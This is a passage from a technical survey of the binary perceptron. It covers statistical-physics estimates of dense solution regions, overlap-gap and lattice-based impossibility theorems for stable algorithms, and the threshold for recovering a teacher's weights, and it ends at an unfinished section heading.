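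Baldassi and colleagues found that, in networks of 201 to 1,601 weights, the number of steps in entropy-driven search grew as N^1.23 at a density of 0.3 and N^1.74 at 0.6. Ordinary annealing took exponential time at 0.3, and at 0.6 it solved no instance with 401 weights, even with very slow cooling. Their fits imply that a network of 1,601 weights at 0.3 takes roughly 5,000 steps of entropy-driven search or 7 billion of annealing. These counts overstate the advantage, because every entropy-driven step includes a full run of belief propagation, but that extra computation doesn't explain the difference between polynomial and exponential growth.

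Coupled replicas also help to explain reinforced belief propagation, which worked for years without a theory to support it. Suppose y replicas attract one another and all send identical messages. Belief propagation then needs to follow only one replica, in which each weight receives an extra message from its counterparts in the other y − 1. If the attraction is infinitely strong, the fixed points of this scheme are exactly those of reinforced belief propagation with reinforcement strength ρ, where y = 1/(1 − ρ). A strength of 0.9 corresponds to ten replicas, and the number grows as the strength approaches 1.

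The correspondence is partly an accident of the approximation, as the 2016 paper acknowledges, because infinitely attracted copies should be identical and add no information. Focusing belief propagation, a version that raises γ gradually, performs almost the same when used as a solver and is easier to compare with theory. Its estimates of the local entropy agree well with the one-step replica calculation up to a density of at least 0.6.

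All these tests used densities of 0.6 or less. They support the claims that dense regions exist and that algorithms find them, but they don't show what happens at 0.77.

### Estimates for the symmetric perceptron

The symmetric model has a proven capacity of 1.816 at κ = 1, which gives these calculations a firm reference point. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, counted groups of y solutions in which each pair differs in a fraction x of the weights. The centre of the group replaces the reference vector. If a dense region exists, such groups must exist for every y and all sufficiently small x.

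For large y, they used the replica-symmetric method and found the same behavior as in the asymmetric model. At short distances, the curves nearly coincide with the curve for no patterns. Once the density reaches about 1.58, the curves no longer rise steadily with distance. They described these results as "certainly not exact", but expected the correction to 1.58 to be small.

Pairs of solutions can be analysed without the replica method, starting from the same pair count that established the capacity. By also computing the second moment of the number of pairs, Baldassi and his co-authors showed that at small densities exponentially many pairs exist at every distance proportional to N, however small the proportion. The proof is rigorous except for one numerical optimisation. The existence of these pairs does not establish a dense region, which requires large groups, and for groups of three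 or four they could derive only upper bounds on the density.

Mihailo Stojnic obtained similar numbers using lifted random duality theory, which replaces the random pattern table with simpler Gaussian variables in a series of increasingly refined approximations, called lifting levels. Each level has a list of parameters that ordinarily appear in decreasing order. In the asymmetric model, the parameters follow this order at the second level, which gives the capacity, 0.833. At higher levels, Stojnic allowed the parameters to come in any order, and the estimated density fell. According to *Binary perceptron computational gap*, the estimate is 0.7764 at the fifth level, by which point successive levels differ by only about 0.001.

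The symmetric model behaves the same way. At κ = 1 the estimate is 1.6576 at the third level and 1.6218 at the fourth, and *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* gives 1.6093 at the seventh. In *Ultrametric OGP*, Stojnic (2026) expects the limit to be between 1.59 and 1.60, close to the local-entropy value of 1.58, and conjectures that this limit is the algorithmic threshold. No derivation connects the reordered parameters to algorithms. Stojnic calls the reordering "counterintuitive and presumably unphysical", and the argument for it is that the resulting estimates agree with others in several models.

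### Planting a solution with a stricter margin

Both local-entropy calculations look for the most crowded solutions without characterizing them. In the symmetric model, a typical solution is isolated because some of its responses are very close to ±κ. A simple way to construct crowded solutions is therefore to start from a vector whose responses all stay within a smaller bound κ₀.

For κ = 1, κ₀ = 0.5 and a density of 0.5, the first-moment formula gives about e^(0.502N) solutions, of which about e^(0.213N) also satisfy the stricter bound κ₀. These stricter solutions are exponentially numerous but make up an exponentially small fraction of the total. Flipping a random 0.1 per cent of the weights changes a response by about 0.063 in root mean square. A response within ±0.5 must move by at least 0.5, or about eight standard deviations, to break its constraint. In a network with a million weights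 and 500,000 patterns, flipping a thousand random weights of a stricter solution will therefore almost certainly leave all the constraints satisfied.

In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) calculated the local entropy around a planted solution. They planted a vector typical at margin κ₀, drew patterns consistent with it, and counted the solutions at the looser margin κ at each distance from it. In the limit of small density, the local entropy is H(d) plus α times the average of ln P, where P is the chance that a vector at distance d satisfies a constraint, given the planted vector's response to it. They proved this assuming that the entropy of an instance stays close to its average, which nobody has established in the form they need.

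They then solved the formula numerically and found two thresholds, both for κ₀ at the smallest value where solutions exist:

- If κ is below 1.429·√(−α/ln α), the local entropy has a maximum at some distance and then dips, so the planted solution sits in a cluster with an edge.
- If κ is below 1.239·√(−α/ln α), there are no solutions at all over some range of distances.

At larger κ, the local entropy rises monotonically. At a density of 0.01, the two formulas give margins of about 0.067 and 0.058, whereas solutions exist down to a margin of about 10^(−30). If a monotonic rise in local entropy is what makes search easy, the calculation therefore predicts that search is hard in nearly all of the range where solutions exist. Barbier and his co-authors set out to test that idea. The scaling √(−α/ln α) matches a known barrier for stable algorithms, which is based on the overlap gap. The best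 algorithm with a proven guarantee needs κ to be at least a constant times √α, which exceeds that scaling by a factor that grows as √(ln(1/α)). The paper leaves open whether better algorithms exist or the local entropy is misleading.

The same study explained why the standard replica method had never found rare clusters in the binary perceptron, although it should count them as well as common ones. The method weights each cluster by its size to the power m, as in k-SAT, normally with m between 0 and 1. The clusters in the symmetric perceptron appear only when m is much larger than 1, which strongly favours big clusters. Part of the curve of complexity against cluster entropy is also not concave, so iterating with m fixed cannot reach it. Adjusting m at every step recovers the missing clusters in the symmetric model. Baldassi and colleagues had earlier tried values of m outside the usual range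 in the asymmetric model and found no such clusters.

### Connected clusters in theorems

Even if there are many solutions at every distance, two nearby solutions may have no chain of single flips joining them through other solutions. Abbe and colleagues proved that long chains do exist. In their theorems, each step within a cluster is a single flip, and a cluster's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members.

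At low enough density, the symmetric model has, with high probability, a cluster that contains two opposite vectors and so has diameter N, the largest possible. For any ε > 0, the asymmetric model has a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)N when the density is below a value that depends on ε and κ. A majority-vote algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster. Because almost all solutions of both models are isolated, these clusters contain only a vanishing fraction of the solutions.

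The proof uses the algorithm to build the cluster. Running it again with one of its arbitrary starting signs flipped gives a second solution, but the weights for later blocks of columns may also differ. Abbe and his co-authors therefore constructed a tree of intermediate solutions between the two runs, block by block. Joining these gives a path along which the arbitrary signs can change one after another.

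The theorem establishes in principle that a vast connected region exists, but only at densities thousands of times smaller than those where the solvers work. At zero margin, the constants in the construction are set for densities up to 0.0001, and for the symmetric model at κ = 1, up to about 3 × 10^(−9).

At higher densities, almost all the solutions that satisfy any given stricter margin lie in clusters whose diameter at the original margin is at least δN, for some positive δ. In the symmetric model, this gives clusters of linear diameter at every density below capacity. The same holds for the asymmetric model if its capacity is a sharp threshold that varies continuously with the margin. Connected clusters therefore exist even where no known algorithm finds a solution, so their existence alone cannot make search easy. Whether they stretch across the whole space might matter. Abbe and his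 co-authors left open whether the largest clusters disappear exactly where efficient algorithms fail.

### Counting paths of solutions

*How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (Barbier, 2024) studies connectivity by counting paths instead of neighbours. Consecutive solutions on a path have overlap m, and m is taken close to 1 to make the steps small. Barbier pointed out that planting at a stricter margin controls how many solutions lie at a given distance, but not whether small steps lead to them.

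The simplest paths are memoryless: each solution depends on earlier ones only through the one before it. Two solutions k steps apart therefore have overlap m^k. With single-flip steps and a density of 0.5, memoryless paths can get arbitrarily far from their start only if the margin κ exceeds about √(0.91 ln N). This threshold is about 2.5 for 1,000 weights and 3.5 for a million, and it keeps growing with N, so at any fixed margin these paths stay near their start once the network is large enough. Monte Carlo walks through the solutions agreed with the calculation when the number of attempted flips was proportional to N. Over longer times, the walks got far from their start at smaller margins, along paths with more complicated correlations.

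*When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (Barbier, 2026) counts these more general paths. Its "connected ensemble" gives equal weight to every path w⁰, w¹, …, w^K of solutions in which consecutive members have overlap m. The calculation must find the best overlap between every pair of positions, and the number of positions grows without limit as m approaches 1. Barbier therefore optimized the overlaps only at 200 widely spaced positions and filled in 700 memoryless steps between each consecutive pair. He also replaced the average of the logarithm with the logarithm of the average, which is justified if separate paths are unrelated. The solutions he obtained are consistent with this condition, since the overlap along a path decays to zero.

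At κ = 1, solutions of these equations exist up to a density of about 0.98. Near that density, the number of steps a path takes to lose memory of its starting point appears to diverge. The corresponding densities are 0.70 at κ = 0.75, where the capacity is 1.15, and 1.33 at κ = 1.25, where the capacity is 2.92.

The typical solutions on these paths have few responses near ±κ, and fewer still as the density rises. Solutions in the middle of a path are more robust than those at its ends because they must have neighbours on both sides. Barbier concluded that training is easy below 0.98 and hard above it, and that the planting calculation overestimates the easy range because it detects nearby solutions without testing for paths.

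The claim that connected solutions disappear above 0.98 is too strong. Abbe and his co-authors proved that clusters of linear diameter exist up to capacity, so the calculation can at most show the disappearance of paths long enough to become uncorrelated with their starting point. It also describes only the most numerous paths. Rarer paths might still exist at higher densities, and Barbier lists searching for them by changing the weights in the count as an open problem.

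### Disagreement over the algorithmic threshold

The estimates for the symmetric perceptron at κ = 1 are far apart:

| Density | What changes there | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Local algorithms can no longer reach memoryless paths (Barbier) | Statistical-physics calculation |
| 0.98 | The most numerous long paths disappear (Barbier) | Approximate calculation |
| 1.58 | Local entropy stops rising steadily with distance (Baldassi and colleagues) | Replica-symmetric calculation |
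| 1.609 | Seventh lifting level (Stojnic) | Numerical calculation, with an expected limit of 1.59–1.60 |
| 1.816 | Capacity | Theorem |

At most one of these values can be the algorithmic threshold. Stojnic reports that controlled loosening-up (CLuP) solvers perform close to the lifted-duality predictions. If they still succeed near 1.6 in large networks, then Barbier's value of 0.98 cannot be the limit for efficient algorithms, though it might still be the limit for walks that move through solutions in small steps.

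For the asymmetric model at zero margin, the estimates agree much better: 0.77 from local entropy, 0.7764 from lifted duality, and 0.755 from extrapolating the results of reinforced max-sum. But nobody has proved that the breakup density equals the algorithmic threshold. A proof would have to show that some efficient algorithm works all the way up to the breakup density and that every efficient algorithm fails above it. So far, efficient algorithms are guaranteed to work only up to 0.327, or 0.60 if one accepts a numerical step.

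Experiments also have trouble settling the question. Baldassi and colleagues noted in 2019 that no one had directly observed the fragmented regions in large networks of the standard model, arguably because they are hard to find. The solutions that solvers reach therefore provide evidence only up to just below the density where the structure is thought to break up.

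## Impossibility theorems for classes of algorithms

The competing estimates for the symmetric perceptron describe which solutions seem accessible, but none proves that an algorithm fails. Such a proof must specify the algorithms it covers. Most impossibility theorems for the binary perceptron cover stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. The usual way to prove that these algorithms fail is to show that the solutions have an overlap gap.

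### The overlap gap

A problem has the overlap gap property (OGP) if there are numbers ν₁ < ν₂ such that any two solutions have overlap either at most ν₁ or at least ν₂. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), a survey by David Gamarnik, defines the OGP for optimisation problems, where the gap applies to every pair of solutions whose objective values are close enough to the minimum.

An overlap gap applies to every pair of solutions, whereas clustering and strong freezing describe typical solutions. An algorithm therefore cannot avoid the gap by finding exceptional solutions.

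The symmetric model at κ = 1 shows how much this matters. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction x of their weights grows or shrinks as

exp N[ln 2 + H(x) + α ln P₂(x)],

where P₂(x) is the chance that both vectors satisfy the same random pattern. At a density of 1.71, the exponent is about +0.002 at x = 0.005, −0.0045 at x = 0.015 and +0.008 at x = 0.05. It is negative for x between roughly 0.007 and 0.032. With high probability, then, no two solutions differ in between 0.7 and 3.2 per cent of their weights. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues proved in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) that there is such a gap at every density from 1.71 up to the capacity of 1.816.

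Typical solutions at 1.71 are much more isolated than this. The same count around a typical solution gives no other solution that differs from it in less than about 13 per cent of the weights. But typical solutions are also isolated at a density of 0.01, where there is no reason to expect a gap.

The gap also limits the rare clusters that Abbe et al. found at every density below capacity. Solutions in a cluster are connected by flips of single weights, which can't jump over a forbidden range of distances, so at density 1.71 no cluster can have a diameter above about 0.7 per cent of the weights. At very low density, Abbe et al. proved that one cluster contains two opposite vectors. Pairs of solutions then exist at every distance, so there is no gap for pairs.

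Larger groups of solutions can have a gap at densities where pairs do not. The m-solution version, or m-OGP, holds when, for some β and a small η, no m solutions have all their pairwise overlaps between β − η and β. For triples at κ = 1, Gamarnik and colleagues proved a gap at densities of 1.667 and above. They expected larger groups to lower the threshold, but at this margin the first-moment method gives worse bounds when m is large. The estimates of 1.58 from local entropy and 1.609 from lifted duality are both below 1.667, so the theorem is compatible with either.

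The benefit of larger groups is clearest in the problem of finding large independent sets, for which Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used a gap to prove hardness. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edges between them. In a sparse random graph with N vertices and large average degree d, the largest one has about 2N ln d/d vertices, and a simple greedy algorithm finds one half that size. Pairs of independent sets have a gap once both are larger than (1 + 1/√2)N ln d/d, about 1.71 times the greedy size. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág lowered the limit for local algorithms to the greedy size by considering many independent sets at once.

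### How a gap defeats a stable algorithm

The argument for pairs takes two independent pattern tables and gradually changes one into the other. Suppose a stable algorithm finds a solution at every stage. The overlap between its current output and its first output starts at 1 and, if solutions of independent instances are far apart, ends at a small value. Because the algorithm is stable, its output changes only slightly at each stage, so at some stage the overlap must fall inside the gap, which is a contradiction.

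The two outputs compared here solve different instances, so a gap within one instance isn't enough. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) therefore defines an ensemble version of the property, in which the gap applies across a family of instances and each solution may belong to a different member.

For groups of m solutions, Gamarnik and colleagues used T + 1 independent tables G₀, G₁, …, G_T and the mixtures

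G_i(τ) = cos(τ)·G₀ + sin(τ)·G_i.

At τ = 0 all T mixtures equal G₀, and at τ = π/2 they are independent. The algorithm runs on every mixture at Q + 1 equally spaced values of τ, and the contradiction follows in four steps.

1. All T outputs coincide at the start, so every pair has overlap 1. If Q is large enough, stability keeps each overlap from changing by more than η in one step.
2. At the end, the instances are independent. A first-moment count shows that no m solutions of independent instances can all lie close together, so any m runs include a pair whose overlap has dropped below the forbidden range.
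3. Ramsey's theorem says that a large enough collection must contain a sizeable group with a uniform pattern among its pairs. Applied here, it gives a large group of runs in which every pair has crossed the forbidden range.
4. Label each pair in that group by a step at which its overlap was inside the range. A second use of Ramsey's theorem gives m runs whose pairs all have the same label. At that step, the m outputs are solutions with all their overlaps in the forbidden range, which the m-OGP excludes.

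The definition of stability allows the outputs for two strongly correlated tables to differ in up to CN + L‖G − G′‖ weights, where ‖G − G′‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The first term allows a small positive fraction of the weights to change even when the tables are almost identical. The theorem applies to stable algorithms regardless of their running time.

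The algorithm's failure probability also only has to be below 1/(9(Q + 1)T), which stays constant as N grows, so it doesn't have to tend to 0. But this constant is extremely small, because Ramsey's theorem requires T = 2^(2^(4mQ log₂ Q)). Even with m = Q = 10, T has more than 10^399 digits, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover an algorithm that fails once in a million attempts at every network size. It does cover algorithms whose failure probability vanishes as N grows, which is the usual meaning of success in this field.

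Gamarnik and colleagues showed that Kim and Roche's majority-vote algorithm is stable in this sense. When the table is rotated by an angle of N^(−0.02) towards an independent one, only a vanishing fraction of the algorithm's output changes. However, the algorithm is for the asymmetric model, while Gamarnik and colleagues' gap is for the symmetric one.

### Small margins in the symmetric model

The gap between where solutions exist and where algorithms find them is greatest in the symmetric model when κ is small. The capacity is then close to 1/log₂(1/κ), which falls very slowly as κ shrinks. The best proven algorithm, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, works only up to a constant times κ².

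The algorithm comes from discrepancy theory. Vectors with M random ±1 entries arrive one at a time, and the algorithm chooses a sign for each to keep every coordinate of the running signed sum small. At the end, with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), no coordinate exceeds K√M in size, where c and K are constants. If the vectors are the columns of a pattern table, the chosen signs solve the perceptron whenever K√M ≤ κ√N, or equivalently α ≤ (κ/K)².

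Gamarnik and colleagues proved that, for all sufficiently small κ, the m-OGP holds from a density of

10κ² log₂(1/κ)

upwards, for a suitable m. Stable algorithms therefore fail there. At κ = 0.01 the formula gives 0.0066, whereas solutions exist up to 0.143.

A counting argument gives the scale κ² log(1/κ). Consider m vectors that differ pairwise in a fraction 2κ² of their weights. Given the responses of the others to a pattern, the response of one more vector still has a random part with standard deviation of about 2κ. The permitted interval from −κ to κ has width 2κ, so the new vector satisfies the pattern with probability at most about 1/√(2π), or 0.4. It therefore satisfies all αN patterns with probability at most about e^(−0.92αN). There are about e^(N·H(2κ²)) positions for the new vector. Once 0.92α exceeds H(2κ²), each further vector reduces the expected number of groups of solutions,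 and a large enough group is impossible. For small κ, H(2κ²) is about 4κ² ln(1/κ), so the α at which this happens is of order κ² log(1/κ).

At κ = 0.01, the vectors in the forbidden group differ in only 0.02 per cent of their weights, or 200 out of a million.

Gamarnik and colleagues also argued that the logarithm cannot be removed by using forbidden groups of equally spaced vectors, because the expected number of such groups stays large at lower densities. A more elaborate arrangement of vectors might remove it. They conjectured that for small κ the algorithmic threshold is of order κ², up to powers of log(1/κ), and more precisely that it is the limit of the m-OGP thresholds as m grows.

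The theorem rules out stable algorithms, but it may not apply to Bansal and Spencer's algorithm, because nobody has proved that algorithm is stable. The function it uses to choose each sign is nonlinear, which makes the effect of a small change hard to follow. The algorithm is online, however, and Gamarnik and colleagues proved separately that at κ = 1, no online algorithm succeeds at densities of 1.77 or more, even with exponentially small probability.

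The proof for online algorithms redraws the last few columns of the table. The algorithm chooses the earlier weights before those columns arrive, so its outputs on the old and new tables agree on all of them. If it succeeded on both tables, the two solutions would be very close together, but a first-moment count shows that no such pair exists.

### A square wave in place of a threshold

The m-OGP can also begin at a low density when the neuron's output oscillates. In the square wave perceptron, the output alternates between +1 and −1 over successive bands of width δ in the response h. With random labels, the capacity is again at most 1 by the first-moment bound, and it approaches 1 as the bands narrow.

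With narrow bands, even similar weight vectors give unrelated outputs. Take δ = 0.05 and two vectors that differ in 1 per cent of their weights. Their responses to a pattern typically differ by 0.2, or four bands, so whether one output is correct says almost nothing about the other. A group of m such vectors therefore fits all the labels with probability close to 2^(−mαN). There are at most

exp N[ln 2 + (m − 1)H(0.01)]

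such groups. At a density of 0.1 and with m = 60, the expected number that fit all the labels is about e^(−0.16N). The m-OGP thus holds at a tenth of the capacity, and narrower bands bring it down to any positive density.

The interpolation argument implies that stable algorithms, including approximate message passing (AMP) with a fixed number of rounds, fail above this density. Reinforced message passing may need more rounds as N grows, which can make its output more sensitive to the patterns. The gap therefore predicts that reinforced AMP will fail but does not yet prove it.

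### Hardness from lattice problems

Another approach covers every polynomial-time algorithm, stable or not, but relies on an unproved assumption about lattices. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some given vectors. Finding a nonzero lattice vector whose length is close to the shortest possible appears to be hard in high dimensions, and much of modern cryptography relies on this. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed that an efficient algorithm for the symmetric perceptron that substantially improves on Bansal and Spencer's would also solve such approximation problems efficiently on every lattice.

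Bansal and Spencer's algorithm reaches a margin of order α^(1/2). Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can reach α^(1/2 + ε) for any fixed ε > 0. This hardness result supports the conjecture of Gamarnik and colleagues and doesn't depend on the geometry of the solutions.

The symmetric perceptron is connected fairly directly to lattice problems. A solution is a combination of the columns of a Gaussian matrix, with coefficients ±1, that is nearly zero in every coordinate. Reducing every matrix entry modulo a fixed number makes the entries nearly uniform, and the combination is still nearly zero modulo that number. Cryptographers already knew that finding such combinations of uniform columns, with small integer coefficients, is as hard as approximating short vectors in the worst-case lattice.

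The reduction loses factors that grow as powers of M, and a gain of α^ε can make up for them only if N is at least a sufficiently high power of M. The density then tends to zero as the network grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed density and margin, which the overlap-gap theorems assume.

### Branching trees and the best Lipschitz algorithm

Ruling out groups of equally spaced solutions doesn't always give the exact point where algorithms fail. Brice Huang and Mark Sellke introduced the branching overlap gap, in which the forbidden groups of solutions are arranged as a tree.

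The tree starts from a pattern table with only part of its randomness revealed. The revealing then continues in several independent ways, each of which can branch again later. The leaves are complete pattern tables, and two leaves are more strongly correlated the later their paths separate. Running the same algorithm on every leaf gives a tree of outputs. If the algorithm is Lipschitz, meaning that its output moves by at most L times the change in the input for some L that doesn't grow with N, then where two paths separate almost exactly determines the overlap of their outputs. So if a Lipschitz algorithm succeeds on every leaf, its outputs form a densely branching tree of good solutions. Conversely, where such trees exist, an algorithm can try to follow one path from the root to a leaf.

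*Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) used this approach to find exactly what Lipschitz algorithms can achieve, a class that includes AMP with a fixed number of rounds and many gradient-based methods. Its theorem describes every distribution of responses that such an algorithm can produce across the patterns, and an AMP algorithm attains each one.

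The description follows one path through the tree as t runs from 0 to 1. At each time, take the expected output of the algorithm given the randomness revealed so far. Let X(t) be the resulting response to a randomly chosen pattern, and V(t) the resulting value of a randomly chosen weight. In the symmetric model these follow

dX = σ dB and dV = w dW,

where B and W are independent Brownian motions. The quantities σ and w are controls, which may depend on the history of their own process and must satisfy

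- σ ≥ 0, and E[w²] = 1 at every time;
- V(1) = ±1, because the final weights are binary;
- E[(σ − 1)²] ≤ (E[w])²/α at every time.

If σ stays at 1, the final responses are standard Gaussian, as they would be for weights chosen independently of the patterns. To keep the responses between −κ and κ, the algorithm has to move σ away from 1, and the last condition limits how far. This limit becomes stricter as the density rises.

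Letting the weights be real numbers on a sphere provides a check. V(1) then need not be ±1, and the best choice is w = 1. At α = 4, the last condition allows σ = 1/2 throughout, so an algorithm can halve the typical response. Random-matrix theory gives the same value for the smallest possible root-mean-square response at this α. With binary weights, an algorithm can't reduce the response as much, because the average of E[w] over time can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80.

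The asymmetric model has a similar but more complicated control problem. The controls include a drift, as in Jo and Lee's problem for online algorithms, and a function that describes how similar the algorithm's outputs are on correlated inputs. This function drops out in the symmetric model, where the best distributions can be attained by algorithms whose outputs on two nearly identical tables are almost orthogonal. These algorithms are still Lipschitz, but only with a very large L.

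These results also give a precise meaning to the rare dense regions in the local-entropy calculations. Lipschitz algorithms need a densely branching tree of solutions, which is a stronger requirement than having many solutions near one centre.

The theorem doesn't yet give a number to compare with 0.327 or 0.77. It determines the distribution of responses up to a small error, so a vanishing fraction of the patterns may still violate the margin. Huang, Sellke and Sun leave the threshold for satisfying every pattern to a companion paper in preparation. For zero margin, Shuangping Li and Gabe Schoenbach's *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (November 2026) notes that the control problem still needs a numerical solution. Li and Schoenbach expect the resulting algorithm to succeed at higher densities than Jo and Lee's.

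### Isolated solutions are out of reach

Even at densities where algorithms succeed, it is a separate question whether they ever find an isolated solution. An overlap gap is hard to use here because the interpolation argument would require controlling the distance between isolated solutions of two different instances, and conditioning on isolation makes the patterns depend on one another in complicated ways. Gong and colleagues found a different argument for the asymmetric model that works at every margin and density.

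They compare the table G with a slightly noisy copy,

G̃ = √(1 − η)·G + √η·G′,

where G′ is independent of G and η is a little larger than (ln N)/N. Suppose a stable algorithm finds isolated solutions of both tables, and draw a small ball around its output on G. The output on G̃ is still inside the ball. Because it is isolated, it must be the only solution of G̃ there.

This is hard to arrange. Flipping any single weight of an isolated solution breaks some constraint, so at least one response must be within order √((ln N)/N) of the threshold. The noise is larger than that, so any particular vector near the old solution solves the noisy instance with probability at most about 1/2. Since no single vector is very likely to be a solution, one can divide the ball into two parts that each have a reasonable chance of containing a solution.

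The two chances then reinforce each other. Vectors in a small ball have positively correlated responses to every pattern, and an inequality due to Loren Pitt implies that a solution in one part makes a solution in the other at least as likely as before. So the ball contains two solutions too often. If S is the probability of finding an isolated solution, both parts contain a solution with probability at least 2S²/9, while the chance that the ball does not contain exactly one is at most about 1 − S. Therefore

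2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S,

which gives S ≤ (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842.

A second theorem shows that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability tending to 1, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to 0. Both results cover low-degree polynomials of any degree well below N/log N. For the symmetric model, the argument works only for isolation over distances somewhat below √N, because a larger ball may contain vectors that violate the same constraint on opposite sides.

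The bound of 0.842 does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds an isolated solution four times out of five. Repeating such an algorithm would not obviously raise the success probability above the bound, since there is no efficient way to check which of the results is isolated.

Li and Schoenbach proved that an online algorithm's probability of finding an isolated solution vanishes, for both perceptrons at every margin and density, with no limit on computing time. Once the algorithm has signed all but the last few columns, at most one way of completing the signs gives an isolated solution, because any two completions are close together, so the algorithm must get every remaining sign right. The remaining columns are statistically interchangeable, so the algorithm can do little better than sign each one as if that column were the next to arrive. Li and Schoenbach showed that signs chosen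 this way rarely form the only valid completion. Their theorem applies even if the nearest other solution is only slightly more than (log N)⁴ flips away, far less than a fixed fraction of N. It also covers Jo and Lee's algorithm, which nobody has shown to be stable.

### Sampling fails at every density

Unlike a search algorithm, a sampler has to produce typical solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) proved in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* that stable algorithms cannot sample approximately evenly from the solutions of the symmetric model at any positive density. The same holds for Boolean circuits of bounded depth, which have a fixed number of layers of logic gates.

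A variant of the neighbour count shows why stability is the obstacle. Take a typical solution of the table G at κ = 1 and α = 1, and add noise with η = 0.0001, which changes a typical entry by about 0.01. The expected number of solutions of the new table at distance x from the old solution is about

exp N[H(x) − 0.28√(4x + η)]

for small x. The exponent is −0.0028 at x = 0 and stays negative until x is about 0.011. In a network with a million weights and a million patterns, the old solution therefore stops working, and the nearest replacement is some 11,000 flips away. Reducing the noise hardly changes that distance. A sampler that outputs typical solutions must therefore make a large jump after an arbitrarily small change in the patterns, provided the network is large enough.

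For stable algorithms, this confirms the prediction about sampling, even though the prediction about search fails in the same model. The theorem also implies that the distribution of a stable algorithm's solutions is always far from uniform.

### Easy problems with a gap, and algorithms outside the theorems

Some problems with an overlap gap can still be solved by efficient algorithms. The standard example has long been random XORSAT, which Gaussian elimination solves, but researchers could treat it as a special case because Gaussian elimination fails if a few of the equations are wrong.

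Li and Schramm found a counterexample without that algebraic structure in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024). They proved that finding a shortest path between two given vertices has an overlap gap, both in sparse random graphs and in complete graphs with random edge lengths. Textbook algorithms solve this problem quickly on any graph. In the sparse case, polynomials with degree of order log N also solve it, although researchers often use overlap gaps to argue that low-degree polynomials fail.

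The shortest-path counterexample is consistent with the interpolation argument, which excludes only algorithms that are both stable and reliable enough. Finding a shortest path in a sparse random graph can be unstable because the path has only about log N edges, and removing one of them can replace it with an entirely different path. The counterexample does weaken the conjecture that the limit of the m-OGP thresholds is the algorithmic threshold for the perceptron. That conjecture is based on several other problems, including k-SAT and independent sets, where the gap thresholds match the limits of the best known algorithms, but this match fails for shortest paths.

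It is also unclear whether the theorems cover the best perceptron solvers. Gong and colleagues expect the linear-programming method of Li and colleagues to be stable, but nobody has proved it, and the stability of iterated linear programs is also an open question. Reinforced belief propagation and max-sum run for more rounds as the network grows, so their sensitivity to the patterns may grow too, but Huang, Sellke and Sun require a fixed L. The stability theorem of Gamarnik and colleagues lets L grow, but only as fast as log N/log log N, which is about 5 for a million weights.

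For the zero-margin asymmetric model, none of these theorems excludes a polynomial-time algorithm that works all the way to 0.833.

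## Recovering a teacher's binary weights

In the storage problem, every extra pattern makes a solution harder to find. When a teacher supplies the labels, an extra pattern also gives information about the teacher's weights, so recovery eventually becomes easier as the density rises. For sign outputs at zero margin, exponentially many other weight vectors fit the same labels below a density of about 1.245, so no method can identify the teacher, however long it runs. Above 1.245, the teacher is the only solution, so trying all 2^N vectors would find it, but approximate message passing (AMP) succeeds only above about 1.49.

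### A free entropy with two maxima

Both densities come from the shape of one curve, the replica-symmetric free entropy. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the replica formula is exact here and in many related problems where each output depends on a weighted sum of random inputs. With p for the overlap with the teacher, the curve is

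F(p) = S(p) − α·U(p).

S(p) is the entropy per weight of vectors that have overlap p with the teacher and with one another. One number can serve for both overlaps because the teacher is itself a typical solution, so two typical solutions overlap with each other as much as either does with the teacher. U(p) is the uncertainty that remains about the label of a new input at that level of knowledge. The formulas are

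S(p) = min over λ of [ln 2 − λ(1 + p)/2 + E ln cosh(λ + √λ·z)],

U(p) = E[H(Φ(√(p/(1 − p))·z))],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable, E the average over it, Φ its distribution function, and H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The highest point of F gives the entropy per weight of the solutions, and its position gives their typical overlap with the teacher.

At p = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − α) ln 2, the first-moment count for random labels. At p = 1 it gives 0, the entropy of the teacher alone. This end point is a local maximum at every positive density because F is negative just below p = 1, where S(p) is of order (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − p)) and U(p) is of order √(1 − p), which is larger. The same square-root behavior isolates typical solutions in the storage problem.

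A second maximum lies at smaller p. At a density of 0.98, it is at p = 0.55 and has a height of 0.115, so a network of 1,000 weights has about e^115, or 10^50, solutions. A typical solution differs from the teacher in 22 per cent of its weights, and the examples do not distinguish the teacher from the other solutions. At a density of 1.22, the maximum is at p = 0.68 and its height is 0.009. The height reaches zero at a density of 1.245, where the maximum is at p = 0.69. Above that density, the teacher's maximum at p = 1 is higher.

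A typical solution errs on about 26 per cent of new inputs just below 1.245, but just above it the only solution left makes no errors. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, put this density, which they call the teacher threshold, at 1.245. Barbier and colleagues and Malatesta and colleagues give 1.249 for the same transition, but the formula above crosses zero at 1.245.

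The teacher has N unknown bits and each label reveals at most one, so recovering them takes at least N examples. Each new label lowers the entropy by U(p), which starts at one bit and falls as earlier examples make the next label more predictable, so the threshold is above 1. By a density of 1.245, a new label adds only about 0.57 bits.

### Where message passing stops

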